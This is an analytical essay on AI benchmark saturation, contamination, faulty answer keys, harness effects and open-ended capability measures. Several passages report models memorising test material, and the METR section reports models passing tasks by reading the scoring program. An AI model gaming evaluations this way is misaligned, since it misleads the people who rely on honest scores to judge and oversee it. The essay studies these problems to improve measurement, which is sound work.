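Akhtar and colleagues take the square root of the number of questions because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise have tiny errors and look unsaturated. This is a choice about how the index should behave, since 400 independent questions give the full precision of 400 questions. There is some justification for using a smaller number, because questions on one test often resemble each other, and differences between harnesses add errors that extra questions can't remove. But the formula ignores that the models answer the same questions, so some of their luck is shared and cancels out in the gap between their scores.

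The choice makes a large difference to the paper's own examples. The last column here is a recalculation from its figures.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in percentage points | Index by default | Index with the full number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
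| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

Changing the settings moves many of the 60 benchmarks into a different band, and some changes matter more than others.

| Change from the default | Agreement between rankings (1 is identical) | Benchmarks that stay in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| Use the third-best score instead of the fifth | 0.92 | 48.3% |
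| Ignore the number of questions | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Use the full number of questions | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues don't report how many benchmarks would be saturated under the other settings, but we can work out limits if they used this formula throughout. Using the full number of questions can only lower an index. Only 11 benchmarks stayed in their band under that setting, so at least 4 of the 15 in the "high" band must have dropped out of the saturated group, leaving at most 25 saturated benchmarks. Ignoring the number of questions can only raise an index. Only 14 benchmarks stayed in their band under that setting, and these must be the 14 already in the top band, so all the others moved up. Moderate ones, such as TruthfulQA, would then count as saturated, bringing the total to at least 30.

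The formula also gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores, which accounts for part of Akhtar and colleagues' finding that larger tests are less saturated.

### Tied at the ceiling or below it

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish stagnation from saturation. In both cases, the top models' scores are too close to separate, but a benchmark is saturated only if those scores are also near its ceiling. Similarly, two people may get the same reading on a bathroom scale because they weigh the same or because they both exceed its maximum.

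In the logistic model, the top models on a stagnant benchmark have similar capabilities, but many questions are still hard for them, so a better model would score visibly higher. On a saturated benchmark, the top models' capabilities are far above the difficulty of nearly every question, so a better model would score about the same as the others.

The index doesn't distinguish between these cases. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, which the best model reaches by definition. LiveBench has a higher index than MATH-500, although its top models score only about 79% while those on MATH-500 score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation, yet its index value places it among the most saturated benchmarks. The count of 29 therefore includes at least one test that may separate models again when a better model arrives.

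A benchmark may be unable to measure further improvement even when scores are well below 100%, because faulty questions can lower the highest achievable score. Someone deciding whether to retire a test has to check the questions that models still get wrong. If those questions are sound, the test is worth keeping.

### When the test itself becomes familiar

Scores can also rise without systems becoming more capable, through contamination, which happens when test questions or close variants of them end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model would solve 50% of a test without having seen any of the questions, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. It gets those right and half of the rest, for a score of 65%.

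Contamination also hides differences between models. Suppose two models would score 50% and 60% without memorised answers. If both have memorised the same 30% of the questions, they score 65% and 72%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. If only the weaker model has memorised them, it scores 65% and beats the better model's 60%.

Akhtar and colleagues cite several signs that models have seen test material before being tested. Balloccu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. When Deng and colleagues removed parts of test questions, GPT-4 and Claude were suspiciously good at filling in the missing parts. OpenAI has said that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant software projects in training.

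Developers can also optimise for a known test without seeing any of its questions. They can train a model on similar questions in the same format, which may teach the format more than the subject. If they only pick the highest-scoring version of a model, its score still tends to overstate its ability. Suppose a company tests 20 versions on the same 400 questions, and each would average 90% over many such tests. If luck affects each version independently, the highest of the 20 scores will be nearly 93% on average. The company can report that score honestly, even though the chosen version is no better than the other 19.

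Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this kind of repeated exposure helps explain why older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, though they say their analysis can't identify the cause. Ordinary improvement would produce the same pattern, because AI systems have had more time to improve since an older test was released. If targeting benchmarks were the main cause, we would expect popular benchmarks to be more saturated than obscure ones of the same age. After accounting for age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between saturation and a benchmark's citations, or how often company reports mentioned it. However, most of the 60 benchmarks were already well known, which makes such a link harder to detect.

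A better check is to test the model on new questions of the same difficulty. If it does much worse on these, its old score came partly from familiarity with the old test, but if it does equally well, it has probably improved.

Hiding a test's questions protects against memorisation, but systems can still improve until the test is too easy for them. This may help explain why the four hidden test sets in Akhtar and colleagues' sample lasted no longer than the public ones. Developers can also learn a hidden test's format and practise for it. Secrecy is still useful because it makes a high score easier to trust.

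### The economics of replacing questions

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine improvement and exposure in an economic model. A question's power to separate the best systems is

discriminating power = closeness of its difficulty to their capability × (1 − exposure)

where exposure runs from 0, for a question nobody has seen, to 1, for one that developers or models know completely. A benchmark's validity is the weighted sum of its questions' power, and lower validity means noisier scores. The model leads to three main conclusions, each of which depends on an assumption.

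Questions become less able to separate systems as those systems improve, so the remaining signal comes from the hardest ones. This follows from assuming that a question works best when its difficulty matches capability, which the logistic model also implies. But a whole benchmark can become better at separating systems after its release, if most of its questions are far too hard at first and systems then approach that level. A later part of the paper simply assumes that improvement always makes validity decay faster.

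The second conclusion is that replacing questions costs more as AI systems become more capable. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder questions cost more to write, and that each further step in difficulty costs more than the last. They justify this assumption by arguing that very few people combine deep expertise with the ability to design a test and an understanding of how AI systems fail, and that hiring thousands of less expert writers doesn't make up for this. Since useful questions have to match the best systems, the cost of replacing them would rise ever faster as those systems improve. The assumption is plausible, but the mathematics adds no evidence for it. If AI tools made hard questions cheap to write and check, the conclusion would no longer hold.

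The third is that private producers invest too little. In an invented example, a new benchmark would cost $3 million and be worth a total of $10 million to everyone who relied on it, including rival companies, customers and regulators. If its maker could collect only 20% of that value, it would get $2 million back and lose $1 million, so it wouldn't build the benchmark even though its total value would exceed its cost. This is the usual problem with public goods, and it applies well to published benchmarks but less to private tests that companies charge people to use. Esposito and Zhang can't say how large the shortfall is because they have no estimate of the share of the value that makers collect.

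They also argue that when a lot depends on a benchmark score, companies will try to influence the choice of questions. They recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing how the makers choose and check them. The model's result in favour of secrecy follows from its assumption that exposure speeds up decay, so it can't show whether hidden tests last longer in practice.

The paper's evidence for scarce expertise comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to help train and evaluate AI. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average they earned about 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience.

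These figures suggest that difficult expert work pays more, but micro1 benefits commercially from the idea that such experts are scarce. The figures also cover training and evaluation work in general, and writing benchmark questions may pay differently. Most importantly, they compare easy and hard tasks, while the model is about how costs change as AI improves. To test the model, researchers would need to know how much it cost to write useful questions for several successive generations of AI systems.

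## Does a top score show that the ability has been acquired?

So far, the explanation for saturation has been that a score tracks capability until it nears the ceiling. Sceptics say instead that developers get better at benchmarks faster than their systems gain the abilities the benchmarks are named after. If so, the main problem is whether the scores measure those abilities, and building new tests more quickly would only produce more scores with the same flaw.

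Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. A written driving exam has high construct validity as a test of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but low validity as a test of whether they can park.

Ulurmak and Kurban relate the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also warn that a gap between scores and performance isn't enough to identify its cause.

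### Can a finite test stand for a general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four co-authors examine how researchers built two benchmarks, GLUE and ImageNet. GLUE's designers informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They narrowed the list mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward formats and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The remaining tasks were all in English and left out much of what linguists study, including how people handle negation. ImageNet's designers said it had the most comprehensive coverage of "the image world", but 45% of the pictures in one version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

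People nevertheless drew broad conclusions from such tests. In January 2021, Microsoft called the SuperGLUE results of one of its models "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and her co-authors think a bigger benchmark wouldn't justify such claims, because any dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices. They recommend using benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks.

A test's limited number of questions can't be the whole objection, though. Pollsters question a thousand people to learn what millions think, and this works because they know who the voters are and can sample them fairly. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that count as understanding language, so nobody can sample them fairly. A finite sample of bugs would be enough for a narrower claim, such as "this model can fix bugs in these 12 programs". The argument is therefore more an objection to naming a test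 after a broad ability than to the test itself.

Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, takes a high score on GPQA to show only that a model can answer self-contained graduate-level science questions. He says the test was never going to show how much that helps a working scientist. His colleague Adamczewski is less comfortable. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than had appeared by the time models scored 50%. He suspects that turning long, real-world tasks into a benchmark always loses some of their complexity.

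### How often do benchmark makers check?

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
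| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Many papers also relied on questions that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

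A benchmark may be valid even if its makers never checked. The experts' judgments were also only moderately consistent, with an agreement score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review does not cover the newest benchmarks.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used 53 models and 56 benchmarks to check whether reasoning tests and knowledge tests measure separate abilities. If they do, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test would. But the rankings often agreed just as well across the two groups as within them.

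One explanation is that the tests don't measure what their names suggest. Another is that better models tend to be better at everything. Among children aged 3 to 15, height would predict vocabulary quite well because both increase with age, but measuring height doesn't test vocabulary. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Their result is compatible with a single overall score such as the ECI, but it gives little support for citing a top "reasoning" score as evidence of reasoning in particular.

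Their clearest example of a misleading name is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to decide who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. A company could therefore raise its bias score by improving its model's reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

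In a subset of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

### The retirement of SWE-bench

SWE-bench illustrates a more basic problem: a test can be marked wrongly. Its tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and must write a repair that passes hidden software tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three people checking each, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

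Over the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the models or the test limited further gains. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

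In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those the task described. For example, the tests for one task covered three bugs in a mathematics library, but the task described only one of them.

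About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If none of them could be passed honestly, the highest legitimate score was about 84%, and the models were already at 81%. So at least part of the apparent slowdown came from the test.

But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning contained memorized details from the release notes for a later version of the software, which named a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. The 31 problems are worth about six percentage points. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them GPT-5.2 solved through memorization, which may also have helped it with problems that had no faults.

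The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 often failed. Auditing those is a good way to find tests that reject correct repairs, but any tests that accept wrong repairs would mostly be among the 362 unaudited problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, which it said was imperfect but less contaminated. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then had AI agents review the tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks. A separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that overall about 30% of the tasks are broken.

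These figures imply that the best model passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means it failed about 144 tasks, so if 249 were broken, it must have passed at least 105 of them. On about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which would let an incomplete repair pass. In the remaining cases, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or the engineers may have been too strict. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, the lower count, the model must have passed at least 56 of them. The score therefore includes both undeserved passes and undeserved failures, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

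### Errors that hide ability

In mathematics, an error in the answer key mostly makes scores understate ability. A model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, and another model can match the key only by making the same mistake or by having seen the key.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the dataset, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of these problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest set, 19 of the original 50 problems had errors. If every one of those errors made the correct answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62%. Someone who saw models level off at 60% could have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

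According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The old version therefore ranked models more reliably than it measured how much mathematics they could do. However, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so its scores are harder to trust than those of companies that have never seen those problems.

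These corrections also show how the problems of invalid tests and fast progress make each other worse. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark. Epoch AI corrected Tier 4 after 11 months, and GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the corrected version by September, less than three months later. Careful checking adds to lead time, but without it, some of the benchmark's lifetime passes before anyone knows what the scores mean. Better models may ease this problem, since both organisations used AI to find errors that would once have been too expensive to look for.

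### Comparing scores with work

Even on a test without errors, a top score may be weak evidence that an AI can do a whole job. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that AI agents have beaten experts at research tasks with a fixed target, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Software can score such tasks, but much of research consists of choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it, and recognising when to start again.

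One test of this used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and web access to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers. Because the findings were not yet public, the agent could not have looked them up or learned them in training.

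The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas much like those of the original authors, then dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and received many of the objections that the human experts later raised. They usually responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of changing the research.

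The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The reviewers had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are now older than the frontier models, so the experiment is better evidence of the gap between engineering and research in mid-2026 than of what the newest systems can do.

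Studies of working programmers also find that the benefits shrink between the task and the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 people to compare matched developers before and after they began using AI tools. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to a project, by 40%. The cumulative effect reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But MIT Sloan reports that the developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total usage did not rise.

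Commits are a weak measure of useful work, because an agent may save its changes more often than a person would. Total app usage is a weak measure of AI's ability, since it depends on how much time people want to spend with apps, which better programming may not change.

METR's 2025 trial directly measured how long sixteen experienced developers took to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them 20% faster. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that the few studies of people using coding agents have had contrasting results.

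METR later repeated the trial with newer tools. The results suggested that AI now saved time, but METR considered the new estimates unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The 19% slowdown therefore describes early 2025. It shows that people can lose time with a tool that scores well on coding benchmarks, and can badly misjudge how much it helps them.

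### Other reasons for slow effects

Output can lag behind ability because people still have to review, approve and distribute the work. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra AI work is a poor substitute for scarce human work. Economists often use a standard formula to describe such cases. With equal weight on AI work (A) and human work (H), both set to 1 at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

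output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180% to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. This illustration assumes equal weights, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases. A small rise in finished software is therefore compatible with a large rise in what AI can do, and doesn't show that the benchmarks were wrong.

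Some disappointments also come from expecting too much of a test. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from many kinds of office work, a model receives all the documents it needs and has to produce a finished piece of work. Adamczewski says that OpenAI presented it as an early sign of automation, which has not yet shown up in productivity statistics. Burnham replies that a high score shows only that AI can do self-contained tasks like those in the test. He thinks AI can do such tasks, since models have become much better over the past year at writing the sort of report that takes him less than a day. A job also involves finding out what needs doing and who has the documents, and GDPval doesn't test either.

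Mathematics is a useful comparison because a researcher can start using AI without waiting for a company to reorganise. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% did in August. In 6%, the authors credited AI with contributing substantially to the research. AI systems have also solved some open mathematical problems. The systems can't have memorised an answer key for these problems because none existed, and nobody could have predicted from a near-perfect score on an old test whether they would succeed.

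This is the best evidence that benchmark scores reflect real ability, at least in mathematics, but it has weaknesses. Mathematicians may simply have become more willing to admit using AI, successes get more attention than failures, and some open problems are open mainly because few people have tried them. Solutions in mathematics are also unusually easy to check, so this evidence doesn't contradict what Kirgis and colleagues found about research that requires judgment.

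### Evidence that would separate the two diagnoses

The two diagnoses lead to different predictions about what happens outside a benchmark when its scores rise.

| What to observe | If models really are outgrowing valid tests | If scores rise faster than ability |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind and difficulty | Scores hold up | Scores drop |
| Different tasks that need the same ability | Results improve too | Results barely improve |
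| Experts' grades for whole projects by successive models | Grades rise, perhaps after a delay | Grades stay low |
| Output when human work is no longer the bottleneck | Output rises sharply | Output rises little |

A model that does equally well on new questions can still be poor at the broader job the test is named after. Comparing different tasks helps detect this, provided researchers choose the tasks before seeing the results and account for general improvement, which Desai and colleagues could not do.

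The last comparison is the hardest to make. In most companies people still decide what to build and whether to release it, so low output could reflect the limits of the people or of the AI. Researchers would need to study projects in which AI also reviews and releases the work, and such projects may be unusual in other ways.

Grades for whole projects are more practical. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. The results would be more convincing if the reviewers didn't know which papers came from AI, and if some came from people who were also given six days. If grades rose from one model to the next, the benchmark scores would have been an early sign of a real ability. If grades stayed at 1 or 2 out of 6 while benchmark scores kept rising, the sceptics would be right about research, even if Burnham was right about short, self-contained tasks.

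## Can harder, renewed or open-ended tests keep up?

Whether new tests can keep up depends partly on their design. AI researchers are trying harder versions of old tests, tests whose questions they keep replacing, scales with no fixed top, and tasks that nobody has yet managed. Each approach has run into a different difficulty.

### Harder sequels

The makers of the three ARC-AGI tests have explained what they changed in each new version and why. In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that don't reason before answering still do poorly on these puzzles.

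For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) kept the grid format but removed every puzzle that programs had solved in a 2020 contest, because it thought brute-force search could solve them. It designed new puzzles around the weaknesses of early reasoning models. The average puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, up from 30. ARC Prize also began to report the cost of solving each puzzle, because a system with unlimited time and money could solve them all by brute-force search.

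Developers could still practise for both tests. They could have a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. The foundation believes this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while reasoning about a puzzle, called green "3" and magenta "6". ARC-AGI numbers its colours that way, but the testers' prompt hadn't mentioned the numbering. This suggests the model had seen ARC-AGI material in training, but doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

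*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as the first major change of format since 2019. Gregory Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that static benchmarks can't capture interactive intelligence, so the foundation switched to games whose goal players have to discover by acting. It also made the test harder to practice for. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, but ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are deliberately unlike the public ones.

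Players score more for using fewer actions, so trying everything is a poor strategy. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the last level is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth. At launch, the foundation compared machines with the second-best of ten players. By April 2026 it was comparing them with roughly the median player among those who had finished the level, so a machine now gets a higher score for the same play.

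The claim that people can solve all the games means that some untrained people can finish each one, not necessarily that most can. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public and kept only those that at least two of about ten players had finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

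### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, and they differ mostly because of what the model could remember. The Standard harness let it keep only its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning from earlier moves and condensed the history when it grew too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

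| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed these two settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The complaint is reasonable for a test of learning, since human players remember why they made their last move.

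The foundation had a reason to distrust special harnesses. One built by university researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such software contains human solutions that don't carry over to unfamiliar games. That objection doesn't really apply to the adapter, whose memory features OpenAI uses in its ordinary products. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

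TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement in the model, so the title slightly overstates the harness's role.

The foundation had said that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching people's efficiency on private games it had not seen before. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

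The foundation released three preview games in July 2025 and the full test in March 2026, so the test took at least eight months to build. With the adapter, it lasted just over five months, less time than it took to build.

ARC Prize has said in advance when it will stop making new versions of its ARC-AGI benchmark. Chollet wrote in December 2024, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible". This is a better commitment than most because it allows new tests but limits what their makers can require. But failing to create such tasks for a while doesn't prove that it is impossible, so the condition would be easier to apply if it said how long builders must try.

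ARC Prize's next test may not meet this condition. The foundation is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Neither is easy for ordinary people. If the next test measures only abilities like these, the foundation will have to explain whether it has changed its criterion or has run out of easy tasks that defeat AI.

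### Renewed questions

Dynabench is meant to avoid the need for replacement benchmarks by continually renewing its questions. The researcher in charge of a task chooses one or more of the best current models as targets. People then write questions meant to fool those models and see the models' answers almost at once. When a model gets a question wrong, other people check that the question is sound and that its author had the right answer. Questions that pass go into a new dataset. Once newer models can answer most of them, the researcher starts another round with those models as the targets.

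Meta AI gives the example of a restaurant reviewer who calls the tacos "to die for" and says it "stinks" not to be able to return soon. A person can see that this is praise, but a model might mistake it for a complaint.

The usual measure is the verified error rate, the share of submitted questions that the model got wrong and that passed the check. If a model got 90 of 1,000 questions wrong and the checkers confirmed 60 of those, the rate would be 6%. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports 38 rounds on the platform, with 5,595 workers and 559,229 questions. This shows that a test can be renewed on a large scale when ordinary people can write the questions.

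Meta AI claimed that this process "cannot saturate", and researchers can indeed always start another round. But it works only while the writers know something that the model doesn't. Any fluent reader can tell whether a restaurant review is favourable, but very few people can write a chemistry question that defeats a model and be sure of the answer. Writers also need more attempts as models improve. To find one question that the model gets wrong, they need about 17 attempts at an error rate of 6%, and 1,000 at 0.1%.

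Comparing rounds is also difficult, because a fall in the error rate from 6% to 4% could mean that the model is better or that the writers were less inventive. Researchers would have to give the old and new models some of the same questions to tell which.

Competitions are a cheaper source of fresh questions. MathArena, launched in 2025, tests models on problems from mathematics competitions soon after the organisers publish them, which leaves little time for the problems to enter training data. This addresses contamination but not saturation, because organisers write for students of much the same ability each year. A model that would win gold this year would probably win it next year too.

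### Measuring in hours

METR's time horizon has no maximum score because it expresses capability as a length of time. METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the tasks to models. It fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × d))

Here d is the number of doublings by which a task is longer than the horizon, and is negative for shorter tasks. At the horizon, d is 0 and the chance is 50%. The value of b sets how quickly the chance falls as d increases.

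If b is 0.6, a model with an eight-hour horizon has a 23% chance of completing a 32-hour task and a 77% chance of completing a two-hour one. Its chance reaches 80% only when the task is 1.6 hours or shorter. So someone who gives the model a day's work can't count on finding it done. The horizon measures how long tasks take human workers, not how long the model works.

The horizon has no upper limit, but every set of tasks has a longest task. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, there are only ten of them, and we estimate the horizon from those ten alone.

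| Tasks passed, out of ten | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 | 26 hours |
| 8 | 79 hours |
| 9 | 202 hours |

A single extra pass raises the estimate from 79 hours to 202. METR's real estimates are steadier because they also use shorter tasks and repeated attempts, but they have the same weakness. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 60 hours. In May 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks didn't give reliable measurements above that length.

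With so few long tasks, a little cheating can also change the measured horizon a lot. A model might pass six of the ten tasks honestly, pass two by reading the scoring program, and fail two. Its horizon would be 79 hours if cheating counts as success, 26 if it counts as failure, and 57 if we drop the two tasks it cheated on. In June 2026, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon because the result depended on how METR scored cheating.

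METR has since changed its tasks. Newsroom America reports that the update by Kinniment and colleagues, released on 20 November 2026, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. METR has extended its scale, but it took about six months after its warning to do so, and at that rate horizons would have roughly tripled in the meantime.

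Newsroom America says the new tasks are "estimated" to take people much longer. If METR estimated these times without watching anyone do the tasks, errors in the estimates would make the horizon wrong too. If people needed half as long as METR thought, the horizon would be twice its correct length, an error equal to 3.6 months of progress.

A longer task set also can't make one number describe every kind of work. Models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, a test of judgement with no automatic check. Naam argues that benchmark builders favour clear-cut tasks because software can mark them. He reports that from June to October, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. If he is right, METR's scale may be sound for well-specified tasks but mislead anyone who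 applies it to a whole job.

### Joining many tests together

The ECI has no maximum score either, although each benchmark in it does. Epoch AI puts the benchmarks on one scale using models tested on more than one of them.

For example, suppose model X scores 50% on an old test and 5% on a new one. If both tests have the steepness of 0.3 used earlier, the logistic model implies that the new test is about 10 ECI points harder. A later model, Y, scores 95% on the old test and 50% on the new one, so Y is about 10 points more capable than X. Epoch AI makes such comparisons for all the models and benchmarks at once by finding the combination of capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduces the real scores.

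The comparison works because X and Y both have informative scores on the two tests. If X had scored 0% on the new test and Y had scored 100% on the old one, we would know that Y was better, but not by how much, because a gap of 40 points on the index would predict almost the same scores as a gap of 80. The index therefore needs a chain of overlapping tests, and a sudden jump in capability can break the chain if no test covers the range in between. It also needs at least a few tests that the best models haven't saturated. Without them, it can still place older models accurately, but not the new ones that people most want to know about.

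Combining tests doesn't correct a bias that they share. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that a similar index, which Anthropic uses internally, might exaggerate how much the models have improved because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. The same concern applies to the ECI to the extent that its benchmarks also favour such tasks.

### Problems that nobody has solved

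Builders can also use problems that people have tried and failed to solve. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI asks mathematicians for unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. This is possible because finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. A number with hundreds of digits may be practically impossible to factor, but a computer can test a proposed factor by division. According to Epoch AI's podcast, each contributor writes a checking program for their problem, and Burnham reviews every problem himself.

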